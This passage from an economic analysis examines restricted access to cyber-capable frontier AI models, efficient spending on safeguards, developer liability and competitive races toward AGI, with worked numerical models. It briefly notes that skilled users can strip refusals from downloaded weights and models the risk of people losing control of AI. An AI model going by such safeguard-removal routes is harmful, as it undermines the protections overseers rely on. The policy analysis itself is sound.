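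Between April and November, open models improved, developers changed their safeguards, and companies and maintainers patched a great many flaws. A simple comparison of attacks before and after any one release would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of the release.

### Defenders, allies and competitors without access

Restriction does more visible harm to the people it leaves out. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that checking customers' identity protects companies that can afford the compliance work, but the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for it. Their maintainers then have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code.

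Anthropic took some account of this problem. Open-source maintainers can apply for access to its models through a separate programme, and part of the $4 million in donations was meant to help them respond to the newly discovered flaws. But the donations are small compared with the $100 million in usage credits. If too few people can check and test patches, more credits will mainly add to the list of unrepaired flaws.

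Users in allied countries depend on the American government as well as the developer for access. The June order made no exception for allies, and its partial lifting two weeks later covered only American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the export controls ended. OpenAI gave the European Commission and other EU bodies preview access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Anthropic had not done for Mythos at the time, according to Claw Times.

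An interruption of less than three weeks can have effects that outlast it. A foreign bank that has lost access once has a reason to keep another model in reserve, even a somewhat weaker one. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* notes that the controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cyber benchmarks. If American restrictions lead foreign firms to adopt Chinese open models, future restrictions will have less effect.

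Restricted access can also distort competition. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were launch partners in Glasswing. A smaller competitor without access may have had to offer a weaker service for reasons unrelated to its skill. This concern is greater when the government selects who gets access, because a firm that was not among Sol's 20 approved customers could not tell who had been chosen or why.

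The usual reply is that most people don't need the model themselves. A dentist's office relies on Microsoft or Apple to find flaws in its operating system. Anthropic says its partners' systems make up a very large part of the world's shared attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. Security companies can also pass on protection. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme in which approved partners build the company's cyber models into their products and services.

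This reply is strong for software like Firefox, where one company fixes the program and sends the update to everyone. It is weaker for a hospital's custom booking system, which no vendor is checking, or for a small library whose maintainer has no access to the model. It also assumes that users install the fixes. The National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, which suggests that many victims may have needed help with updates and settings rather than a better model. A vendor can offer that help but often can't impose it.

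### Was the danger real, or was Anthropic short of processors?

Sceptics had two other explanations for why Anthropic gave Mythos to so few organisations. One was that it wanted publicity. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed everyone when he came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks granted that the warning was partly true. The other was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely.

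The danger was real. Maintainers patched flaws that people and automated tests had missed for decades, and AISI independently judged the model one of the largest advances in cyber capability it had seen. But announcing that a model is too powerful to release is also a memorable way to advertise it. OpenAI and Google later restricted their own cyber models on similar grounds, which makes Anthropic's caution look less unusual, although competitors can copy successful marketing too.

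The warning also hurt Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, officials grew more concerned because of what the company had told them about Mythos. In June, that concern contributed to an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline. Anthropic may not have expected this in April, so the order is little evidence of its motive then. But it suggests that a company would be taking a considerable risk if it exaggerated a danger for publicity.

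Anthropic was short of computing power, at least by June. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks at launch, planned to charge for usage after that, and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity. But the Fable 5 release is also the best evidence that a shortage does not explain the limits on Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, sold at the same price, and a request to either should need about the same amount of computing power. Yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone who would pay and limited Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted.

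The reason for the April restriction is less clear, because there was no public version to compare. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as its successors, which may mean that it was expensive to run. If so, a general release might have been impossible even if Anthropic had thought it safe. But a company desperately short of processors would probably not have promised $100 million in free usage, even though the credits cost it less than their list price and partners may not have used them all. Most plausibly, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk, and a shortage of computing power made that decision easier.

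## How much safety spending is efficient

A developer that restricts a model loses sales and also has to pay to build classifiers, vet applicants and guard the weights. Each additional dollar of safety spending tends to prevent less harm than the one before. Spending is efficient when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of harm.

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose one classifier costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm. A second costs the same but catches only the few attacks the first missed, preventing another $500,000 of expected harm. Together they prevent more harm than they cost, but only the first is worth buying. Efficient spending therefore usually does not prevent all harm.

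### Safeguards, security and downstream defence

Safeguards, such as the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5, reduce harmful use while the developer controls access, but they don't stop an attacker who has an adequate substitute for the model. Security, such as protecting the weights from theft, prolongs the developer's control and so keeps the safeguards useful for longer, though it doesn't stop customers from misusing the model. Downstream defence, such as patching software, works whether or not anyone controls the model.

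How much to spend on each depends on how long control will last.

### A model of spending on safeguards

Suppose a model without safeguards would do H of harm a year. The developer spends s on safeguards once, at the start, which cuts the yearly harm to H·e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. If k is 0.1 and s is in millions of dollars, each extra million removes just under a tenth of the remaining harm. The developer loses control at rate λ, after which the safeguards have no effect.

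At a discount rate of r, control lasts an average of 1/(r + λ) discounted years, the same expression as for the time that a restriction takes from attackers. The costs that depend on s are therefore

s + H·e^(−ks)/(r + λ).

One more dollar prevents harm of kH·e^(−ks)/(r + λ). Setting this equal to 1 gives the efficient level:

s* = (1/k)·ln(kH/(r + λ)).

If the formula gives a negative number, the efficient level is zero. The table uses invented values of H = 100, k = 0.1 and r = 0.05, with money in millions of dollars.

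| Average length of control | Efficient spending | Spending by an owner that bears a quarter of the harm | Share of all future harm that safeguards can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | 53.0 | 39.1 | 100% |
| 5 years | 36.9 | 23.0 | 20% |
| 2 years | 29.0 | 15.1 | 9.1% |
| 1 year | 22.5 | 8.7 | 4.8% |
| 6 months | 15.8 | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| 3 months | 9.0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| About 5 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

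As the period of control gets shorter, efficient spending falls much less than proportionally. Six months of control is a tenth as long as five years, but it justifies more than 40 per cent as much spending, because the first few million dollars prevent so much harm. Efficient spending reaches zero at about five weeks of control, because even the first dollar then prevents no more than a dollar of harm.

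An owner that bears only a share χ of the harm acts as if H were χH, so it spends (1/k)·ln(1/χ) less than is efficient. If it bears a quarter of the harm, it underspends by 13.9, which is 38 per cent of efficient spending when control lasts five years and 87 per cent when it lasts six months. The cost to society is the same for both durations, because the owner saves 13.9 while harm rises from 10 to 40. If such an owner expects control to last less than about five months, it spends nothing.

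Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/e) of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule of thumb to the control of AI agents. The same limit holds in the model here. If L = H/(r + λ) is the harm that safeguards can reach, then s*/L = ln(kL)/(kL), which is never more than 1/e. With six months' control, efficient spending is 32 per cent of a reachable harm of 48.8. With five years, it is only 9 per cent of 400.

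The ceiling of 37 per cent of the expected loss depends on each dollar preventing less loss than the last. A safeguard that works only when complete may justify spending more. For example, it is worth buying if it costs $60 and prevents a certain loss of $100.

Spending nothing on safety can be efficient when the stakes are low. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI and decides how much to spend on defending it. That amount depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the size of a possible breach loss. If this product is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Above 1, the firm takes the square root of the product, subtracts 1, and spends that much for each unit of AI it deploys. A product of 4 therefore justifies one unit of defence per unit of AI, and a product of 9 justifies two. A firm that sensibly spends nothing today may need to start as its AI becomes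 more capable.

The length of control matters only for costs that the developer pays in advance, such as designing and testing classifiers. Staff who review suspicious accounts cost money only while control lasts. If all safety spending were like the spending on reviewers, and each million per year were equally effective, the efficient amount would be 23.0 million a year, however soon control might end. A developer that expects to lose control within weeks may therefore have good reason to cancel a long research project on safeguards, but not to dismiss its reviewers.

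### Harm after control ends

The discounted total of all future harm is 2,000. With six months' control, safeguards can prevent at most 48.8 of this, so even free and perfect safeguards would leave 97.6 per cent of the harm. This assumes that harm continues at 100 a year forever, which is unlikely for software flaws.

Suppose instead that the total is still 2,000 but the yearly rate halves every six months as people repair their systems. Harm then starts at about 2,870 a year, safeguards can reach 42 per cent of the total, and efficient spending rises from 15.8 to 44.3. But early harm doesn't always justify more spending, because efficient spending depends on the amount of harm that would occur during control. If the rate starts at 100 a year and halves every six months, safeguards can still reach 42 per cent of the harm, but the total is much smaller and efficient spending falls to 10.7.

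Safeguards that survive release would make a larger difference. If they still worked against a tenth of harmful use after control ended, efficient spending would about double, from 15.8 to 31.9, because the period after control ends is much longer than the period of control. If they survived completely, efficient spending would be 53.0, the same as with endless control. Skilled users can remove ordinary refusals from a downloaded model, but they might find it harder to restore knowledge that the developer had left out. Leaving out knowledge would still help only against people using that developer's model. When control ends because a rival publishes an equivalent model, attackers can use that one, with whatever safeguards the rival chose.

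Downstream defence can keep preventing harm after control of a capability ends. In the six-month case, the first dollar spent on safeguards prevents $4.88 of harm. If a dollar of defence reduced yearly harm by the same amount and the protection lasted forever, it would prevent $200. In practice, protection wears out because programmers write new code and newer models find flaws that older ones missed. If it lasted two years on average, the first dollar of defence would prevent about $18, still almost four times as much as the first dollar of safeguards. But if control lasted five years, the first dollar of safeguards would prevent $40, more than the first dollar of this two-year defence.

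Patching and safeguards are also partial substitutes. If patching halves H, efficient spending on safeguards falls by 6.9, so a developer planning extensive patching should plan to spend somewhat less on safeguards.

Security, by contrast, is worth more when the safeguards are good, since controlling a model with no safeguards prevents none of this harm. It is also worth more when theft is one of the few ways control could end. In the earlier example of five routes, perfect protection against theft lowered λ from 2.0 to 1.9, which adds only about nine discounted days of control. With 15.8 spent on safeguards, each year of control prevents harm of about 80, so the protection is worth about 2.0, unless the thief is much more dangerous than the average user. If λ were only 0.2 and the developer had spent 36.9 on safeguards, the same reduction of 0.1 would add 2.7 discounted years and be worth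 about 260.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

Harm of $100 million a year is small compared with some of the risks that worry AI researchers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same exponential curve for the risk of human extinction, whether from malicious use or from AI itself. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

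In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Even counting only the lives of people already alive, the best level of spending is about 16 per cent of national output every year. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best level averages 8.1 per cent. Spending at least 1 per cent is justified in 65 per cent of the simulations, although that share depends on the ranges of values Jones chose.

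Spending nothing is best in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk is small and spending would do little to reduce it. In the main case, half the risk is preventable. If only a tenth were, the best amount would be zero, even though extinction would be just as likely. A very large possible harm therefore doesn't justify safeguards that will stop working before the harm occurs, though it may justify spending on something that lasts longer.

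The benefits of safety research can last longer, because its results also apply to later models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a laboratory that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. Gan models the risk that people lose control of AI, not the risk that criminals misuse it. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later risk, so research done earlier reduces risk for longer.

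In the scenario, half of the computing power initially goes to improving the models, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. If a regulator moves some of the customers' share to safety, with more of the extra safety research done early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent. If the assumed probability is 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14 per cent.

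The regulator could instead take the computing power from work on better models. This gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it delays both the better models and the day when the laboratory can give customers the computing power it no longer needs for development. In the main case, taking computing power from customers sacrifices less if they would have more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power once development is finished. Below that share, the regulator should take some from model development too.

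### What a provider can recover through its fees

Even a provider that pays for none of the harm has a commercial reason to invest in safety, because business customers will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one provider that sells access to several competing firms. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The agency's reputation would suffer, but the provider would lose nothing directly.

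The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its own access fee, adds safety training with its own data, and competes for consumers. A firm's training helps only that firm, but the provider's helps all of them, so the provider invests more when more firms buy access.

The provider recovers only part of what its work is worth. If the provider and a firm have equal bargaining power, a subscription gives the provider half of the firm's gain from using the model. A per-token fee gives the provider less because a higher price per token makes the firm less competitive, so each dollar of fees costs the firm more than a dollar.

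When the firms also do some training, a provider that recovers a share f of the gain invests f^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much as would be best for the whole industry, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firms' own tasks. With f and ρ both at 0.5, the provider invests only a quarter of that amount. The firms' products don't become less safe, because each firm makes up the difference with its own training, but the firms repeat work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

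If the provider does so much that the firms add nothing, its decision alone determines how safe the products are. It may invest less or more than would maximize the industry's profit. Recovering only part of the gain leads it to invest too little, while competition among the firms pushes it to invest too much, because each firm overvalues safety as a way to take customers from the others. When the provider invests too little, the firms would together be willing to pay it to do more. But they negotiate separately, and each would be paying for a benefit that its rivals also receive.

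Tsoy also finds that a firm that could switch to an open model can negotiate a lower fee, but this doesn't change how much the provider invests. If firms actually use the open model, total safety investment is generally lower, because they no longer share the benefit of a provider's training.

The analysis excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as developers add training data, mainly errors that cost the customer money. But the victims of an extortion gang may have no connection to the provider or its customers. The provider can recover almost none of what it spends on preventing that kind of harm through its fees, so liability or regulation has to supply most of the incentive.

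### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can make products less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model for particular uses.

In the simplest example, a general developer builds a model and a specialist improves it. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms share revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's final safety level is 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

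Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing entirely, because the specialist will raise safety from zero to 0.49 by itself. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to 0.0049, just enough to keep it in business. Without the rule, the developer would have kept investing, because if it had stopped, the specialist would have raised safety only to 0.25, leaving less revenue to share.

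Safety falls only a tiny amount in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum lowers safety whenever both firms get part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

Requirements on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would also gain by agreeing to these levels without a regulator, but the specialist would have a reason to break the agreement once the developer had invested. The rule holds the specialist to its level, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

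*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by Laufer in Fast Company Middle East, compares the weak rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties, in which case the suppliers may relax their own checks. The European Union's AI Act regulates both general model providers and the companies that build on their models, so whether it avoids this problem depends on how demanding the requirements are for each group. A rule aimed only at the security companies that build OpenAI's cyber models into their products would be closer to the case that backfires.

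In Tsoy's model, a minimum for either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

The timing of the bargain may also explain part of the difference. Laufer's firms agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the developer keeps its share of the revenue even if it invests less in safety. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it earns less from a less safe model. A regulator worried that a safety rule might backfire could therefore check whether contracts let customers pay less for a less safe model.

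Both models also assume that customers will pay for safety. If they would pay nothing for it, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak minimum standard would have no existing investment to displace. This case is closer to what happens when the harm falls on strangers rather than customers.

### Developer liability when the harm exceeds the assets

Making the developer liable for harm to strangers raises χ, the share of the harm it bears. In the model of safeguards, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose the efficient level. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who may cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, the accident costs the same as one that does $30,000 of harm.

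The expected harm of $100 million a year could come from a thousand incidents that cost $100,000 each, or from a 1 per cent yearly chance of a single disaster that costs $10 billion. A developer worth $2.5 billion can pay for the small incidents, so liability leads it to spend the efficient amount on safeguards. It could pay for only a quarter of the harm from the disaster, even though the law makes it liable for all of it. When the risk is a single disaster, it therefore spends $13.9 million less on safeguards than it should.

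The problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because the developer pays for harm it causes only if it took less than the required care. The table assumes five years' control and a court that sets the required care at the efficient level of 36.9.

| Developer's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 36.9 | 36.9 |
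| $4 billion | 27.7 | 36.9 |
| $2.5 billion | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| $250 million | 0 | 0 |

With $4 billion, a negligent developer would spend 27.7 and expect to pay another 10 in damages, so full care is slightly cheaper. With $2.5 billion, negligence costs 33.0 in total and the developer prefers it. The rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, which will be difficult while safeguards change every few months.

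People whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care and, as Shavell (2005) explains, also take part in dangerous activities too often. An AI developer in this position might release a model that it would have kept back if it had to pay for all the harm the model caused.

Insurance could cover harm beyond the developer's assets, but the developer has little reason to buy it. A company worth $2.5 billion that insured against $10 billion of harm would pay three quarters of the premium for losses it would never have to bear. The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (1986) finds that this leads to efficient care if insurers can observe what the company does and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company takes no care. An insurer could easily check whether a developer has classifiers, but would find it harder to judge whether they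 will stop next year's jailbreaks.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may undesirably exclude some parties. A small laboratory might easily afford to pay for the expected harm from its model but not for the worst case. Regulators could also require particular safeguards, an approach that doesn't depend on the developer's wealth. Safeguards make the model safer, but the developer still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may release too many models.

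The effect of liability also depends on who paid for the harm before. If the law shifts some existing liability from business customers to the provider, Tsoy finds that the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody changes their safety investment. New liability for harm that nobody previously paid for can increase safety investment if spending can prevent much of that harm. Otherwise, liability mainly makes the business less profitable and may reduce safety investment.

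A developer that is liable only for misuse of its own service stops paying once attackers move to a stolen copy or another company's model. This liability gives it a reason to spend on safeguards, but little reason to spend on security or downstream defence. Extending liability to harm done with stolen weights would strengthen the incentive to spend on security. Making a developer pay for harm done with a model that a rival developed independently would be hard to justify, so downstream defence probably needs other funding.

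### Why shared knowledge and defence are underfunded

Knowledge of how to make models safer is non-rival. Suppose ten developers have models like the one in the example, with six months' control, and research on safeguards helps all of them equally. Efficient total spending on this research is 38.9. But even if each developer bears all the harm from its own model, none will pay for more research once the total reaches 15.8, because each ignores the benefit to the other nine. If each bears a quarter of the harm, the total stops at 2.0.

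A developer could keep its safety technique secret and sell a safer model. That would give it a reason to do the research, but its competitors' models would stay more dangerous than necessary. Romer's hard-disk design raises the same problem.

The commercial reward for safety may be small. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. In 1959 Volvo developed the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use it. Volvo's decision shows that a company may share a safety invention voluntarily, but not that companies will pay for enough research to produce the next one.

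Downstream defence is underfunded for a similar reason. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), firms may rationally invest too little in cybersecurity because attacks on them also harm others. For example, a company that pays to repair a free software library also protects its competitors.

Public money could cover part of the shortfall in safety spending. Jones asks whether governments should tax the processors used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Tsoy suggests subsidising the provider's safety work and recovering part of the cost through taxes on the firms that benefit, none of which would pay for the work alone.

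A fund for safety research would have to decide what counts as safety. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable, and that outsiders find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. A developer could therefore use a subsidy for research it would have done anyway, or for work that increases the harm its safeguards have to prevent. Spending on patches for widely used software is easier to check, because the fund can see whether the maintainers released the patch.

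## What changes when other firms have the capability

Often, a few firms have equally capable closed models, which is a middle case between control by one owner and free diffusion. Each firm can refuse customers, but it cannot keep the capability scarce on its own, because those customers can apply to the other firms.

Suppose three firms check applicants independently, and every attacker applies to all three.

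| Share of attackers each firm's check stops | Attackers who get access somewhere |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 27% |
| 90%, 90%, 50% | 60% |
| 99%, 99%, 50% | 51% |
| 90%, 90%, none | 100% |

A sole owner whose check stops 90 per cent of attackers would let in only 10 per cent. With three firms, the share of attackers who get in depends mostly on the least strict firm. If the two stricter firms in the second row improve their checks to 99 per cent, that share falls from 60 to 51 per cent. If the least strict firm instead improves its check to 90 per cent, the share falls to 27 per cent.

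Having several firms also protects defenders from being wrongly shut out. If three firms each wrongly reject 5 per cent of defenders, and do so independently, only one defender in 8,000 is rejected by all three. The share would be higher if the firms distrusted the same unusual applicants.

Restraint costs a firm a larger share of its profit, and prevents less harm, when it has rivals. In the earlier market, a sole owner that cut its sales by a third gave up 11 per cent of its profit. Suppose three firms share that market, and each decides how much to sell given what the others sell. Each then sells 22.5 uses at a price of 32.5. If one firm cuts its sales by a third, to 15, the other two raise theirs to 25 each. Total use falls only from 67.5 to 65, and the firm that cut its sales loses 26 per cent of its profit. At a harm of 30 per use, the sole owner gave up 225 in profit to prevent harm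 of 450, while the firm with rivals gives up 131 to prevent harm of 75. If the rivals competed on price and had spare computing power, they would replace all the missing sales.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

A firm can also show restraint by releasing its model later. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a 2026 working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two firms whose new models may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model now, or test it privately and decide later. A release shows everyone whether the model is safe, but a private test may miss a danger. If the first model on the market is safe, its developer keeps more than half the customers even after the rival arrives. The two models may also share flaws, because the firms build them in similar ways.

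Two invented cases show how this can lead firms to release too early or too late. In both, a safe model earns 100 per period from the whole market. An unsafe model costs its developer 100, and the developer then withdraws it. Firms that release together split the gain or loss, and their models are both safe or both unsafe.

In the first case, the models are 55 per cent likely to be unsafe, tests detect every unsafe model, and a firm that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market. In the second, the models are 60 per cent likely to be unsafe, tests detect three quarters of unsafe models, and a firm that releases first keeps 60 per cent of the market.

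| What the firm and its rival do at first | Firm's expected profit, first case | Firm's expected profit, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| The firm releases, the rival waits | 26 | 4 |
| The firm waits, the rival releases | 9 | 16 |
| Both release | 17.5 | 10 |

In the first case, releasing now is more profitable whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore release and earn 17.5 each, although they would earn 22.5 if both waited. In the second case, waiting is always more profitable, because a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether its own model is safe. Both firms therefore wait and earn 6.9 each, although they would earn 10 if both released.

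Choi and colleagues find that a stronger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. As the models become more likely to be unsafe, the main problem changes from racing to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if they cooperated. Shared flaws also make a race more likely, because if one model is safe, the other probably is too. The firms therefore expect to compete later, which makes an early lead worth more.

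"Too early" and "too late" here refer to the firms' joint profit. Society bears more of the harm than the firms do, so a delay that costs them money may still be good for everyone else. According to the paper, society is usually better off if both firms wait when the possible harm is large.

The paper also derives the liability that would align the firms' joint interests with society's. If a safe model earns its developer 100 and gives consumers another 200, while an unsafe one causes 300 in harm, the developer should pay 100 for the harm. Paying for all of it would make the developer too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit. But this liability would not prevent a race, since the firms in the first case already pay 100 and still release too early. To prevent one, policymakers would also have to reduce the first-mover advantage or the similarity between models, or regulate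 releases directly.

The model's key assumption is that withdrawing an unsafe AI system ends the harm. This is reasonable for a closed system but not for one whose weights have been published. The model also assumes that one period of use reveals any danger, but attackers may take months to work out how to misuse a new capability.

### Racing to build the next model

Competition also affects how much firms spend on safety while they are building a model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first, but its AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total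 resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a firm values a safe success at 100 and a catastrophe at −200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever succeeds. Building AGI is then worth −20 to the winner, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues expects −80, because it would suffer from a catastrophe and gain nothing from the rival's safe success, so it does better to stay in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls these conditions a "suicide region". In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe enlarges the region instead of deterring the firms, although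 well-designed liability can deter them.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. They make AGI more dangerous when it does and safer when it doesn't, because firms that expect to gain from AGI put some of them into safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

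These results depend on the assumption that being first is enormously valuable. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that concentration might instead increase risk, because a few firms with monopoly profits can afford to develop powerful models faster and can pressure suppliers of chips and talent.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one firm's restraint would achieve in a race to develop frontier AI. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but considers only the part of the added danger that it would bear itself.

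| Laboratories and what they do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, one of which slows down | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as applying the same limit to all three would.

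Devoting more computing power to safety also reduces risk much less without a limit on speed. If every laboratory devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, it would be 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

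The 75 per cent is an assumption, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows what would follow from such a race and isn't evidence that real laboratories are in one. If the assumed chance is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent.

In the same model, laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Keeping research excludable therefore helps drive the race. But the model covers loss of control over AI, not misuse, and leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't justify publishing an AI system that can break into computers.

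### Prices and revenue when rivals arrive

An open-weight rival puts more pressure on prices than a closed one, because competing hosts can all serve it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) argues from these two Chinese releases that how much this hurts closed developers depends on what else they sell.

The open model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's comparable o1-preview cost $60. Kimi K3, another open model, cost $15 in July 2026, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. But Kimi used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so running a standard set of tests with it cost only 29 per cent less than with Sol. Open models are therefore not always cheap, especially if they need a lot of hardware.

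The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent around each release, but different companies lost the most. After R1, Nvidia fell 17 per cent, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia fell 4.6 per cent, while two Chinese developers of open models lost far more. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, fell 35 per cent and MiniMax fell 17 per cent. Futures linked to OpenAI fell only 5.0 per cent, and those linked to Anthropic only 1.8 per cent. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices on those days, including company earnings and, in July, the conflict between the United States and Iran.

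Taboga argues that open models redistribute profits instead of eliminating them. Customers usually buy a service that includes software tools, reliable computing power, support and a contract with someone they can hold responsible. Large American firms sell all of these, none of which come with published weights. Moonshot had to pause new Kimi subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

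These advantages slow the loss of customers but don't prevent it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, the closed models of four leading American laboratories fell from 64 per cent of usage in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026. Use of these models still grew almost fortyfold, because the whole market grew even faster.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from the same marketplace to measure how quickly a model loses its value. Model weights do not wear out, so a model loses market share only because something better or cheaper appears. A typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from rivals, both open and closed, take about four fifths of the lost share.

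Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model when other firms gain the same capability. The price of a given level of quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money. A developer that keeps its price unchanged can therefore lose most of its market.

OpenRouter data probably overstate how quickly large businesses switch models, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. The speed also varies by use. A frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, but its share of role-play takes seven months to halve, and its share of translation does not decline.

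### What this leaves to pay for safety

If the market were not growing, a model that lost share this quickly would earn about as much over its whole life as in four months at its initial rate. The developer would have to use that revenue to cover training, safeguards and security. So far, growth has compensated for much of the loss. On OpenRouter, the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start, in a market that had grown about twelvefold. Safety budgets may therefore come under more pressure when growth slows.

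The short life of each model also affects which safeguards are worth funding. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses about 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, far less than any single model does. If safety knowledge lasts as long, a developer has much more reason to pay for a classifier it can reuse than for one it has to rebuild with each release.

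A firm with low profit margins loses less by refusing a suspicious customer, but it has less money for the checks that identify one. It also can't easily raise its price to cover those checks unless its competitors do the same. Suppose several firms charge 10 per use, which just covers their costs, and the checks cost another 5. If only one firm adds them and charges 15, its customers leave, but if a rule requires every firm to add them, the price rises to 15 everywhere. Competition is therefore less of an obstacle to safety spending when the same requirement applies to every supplier, including those that host open models.

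### Standards imposed by powerful customers

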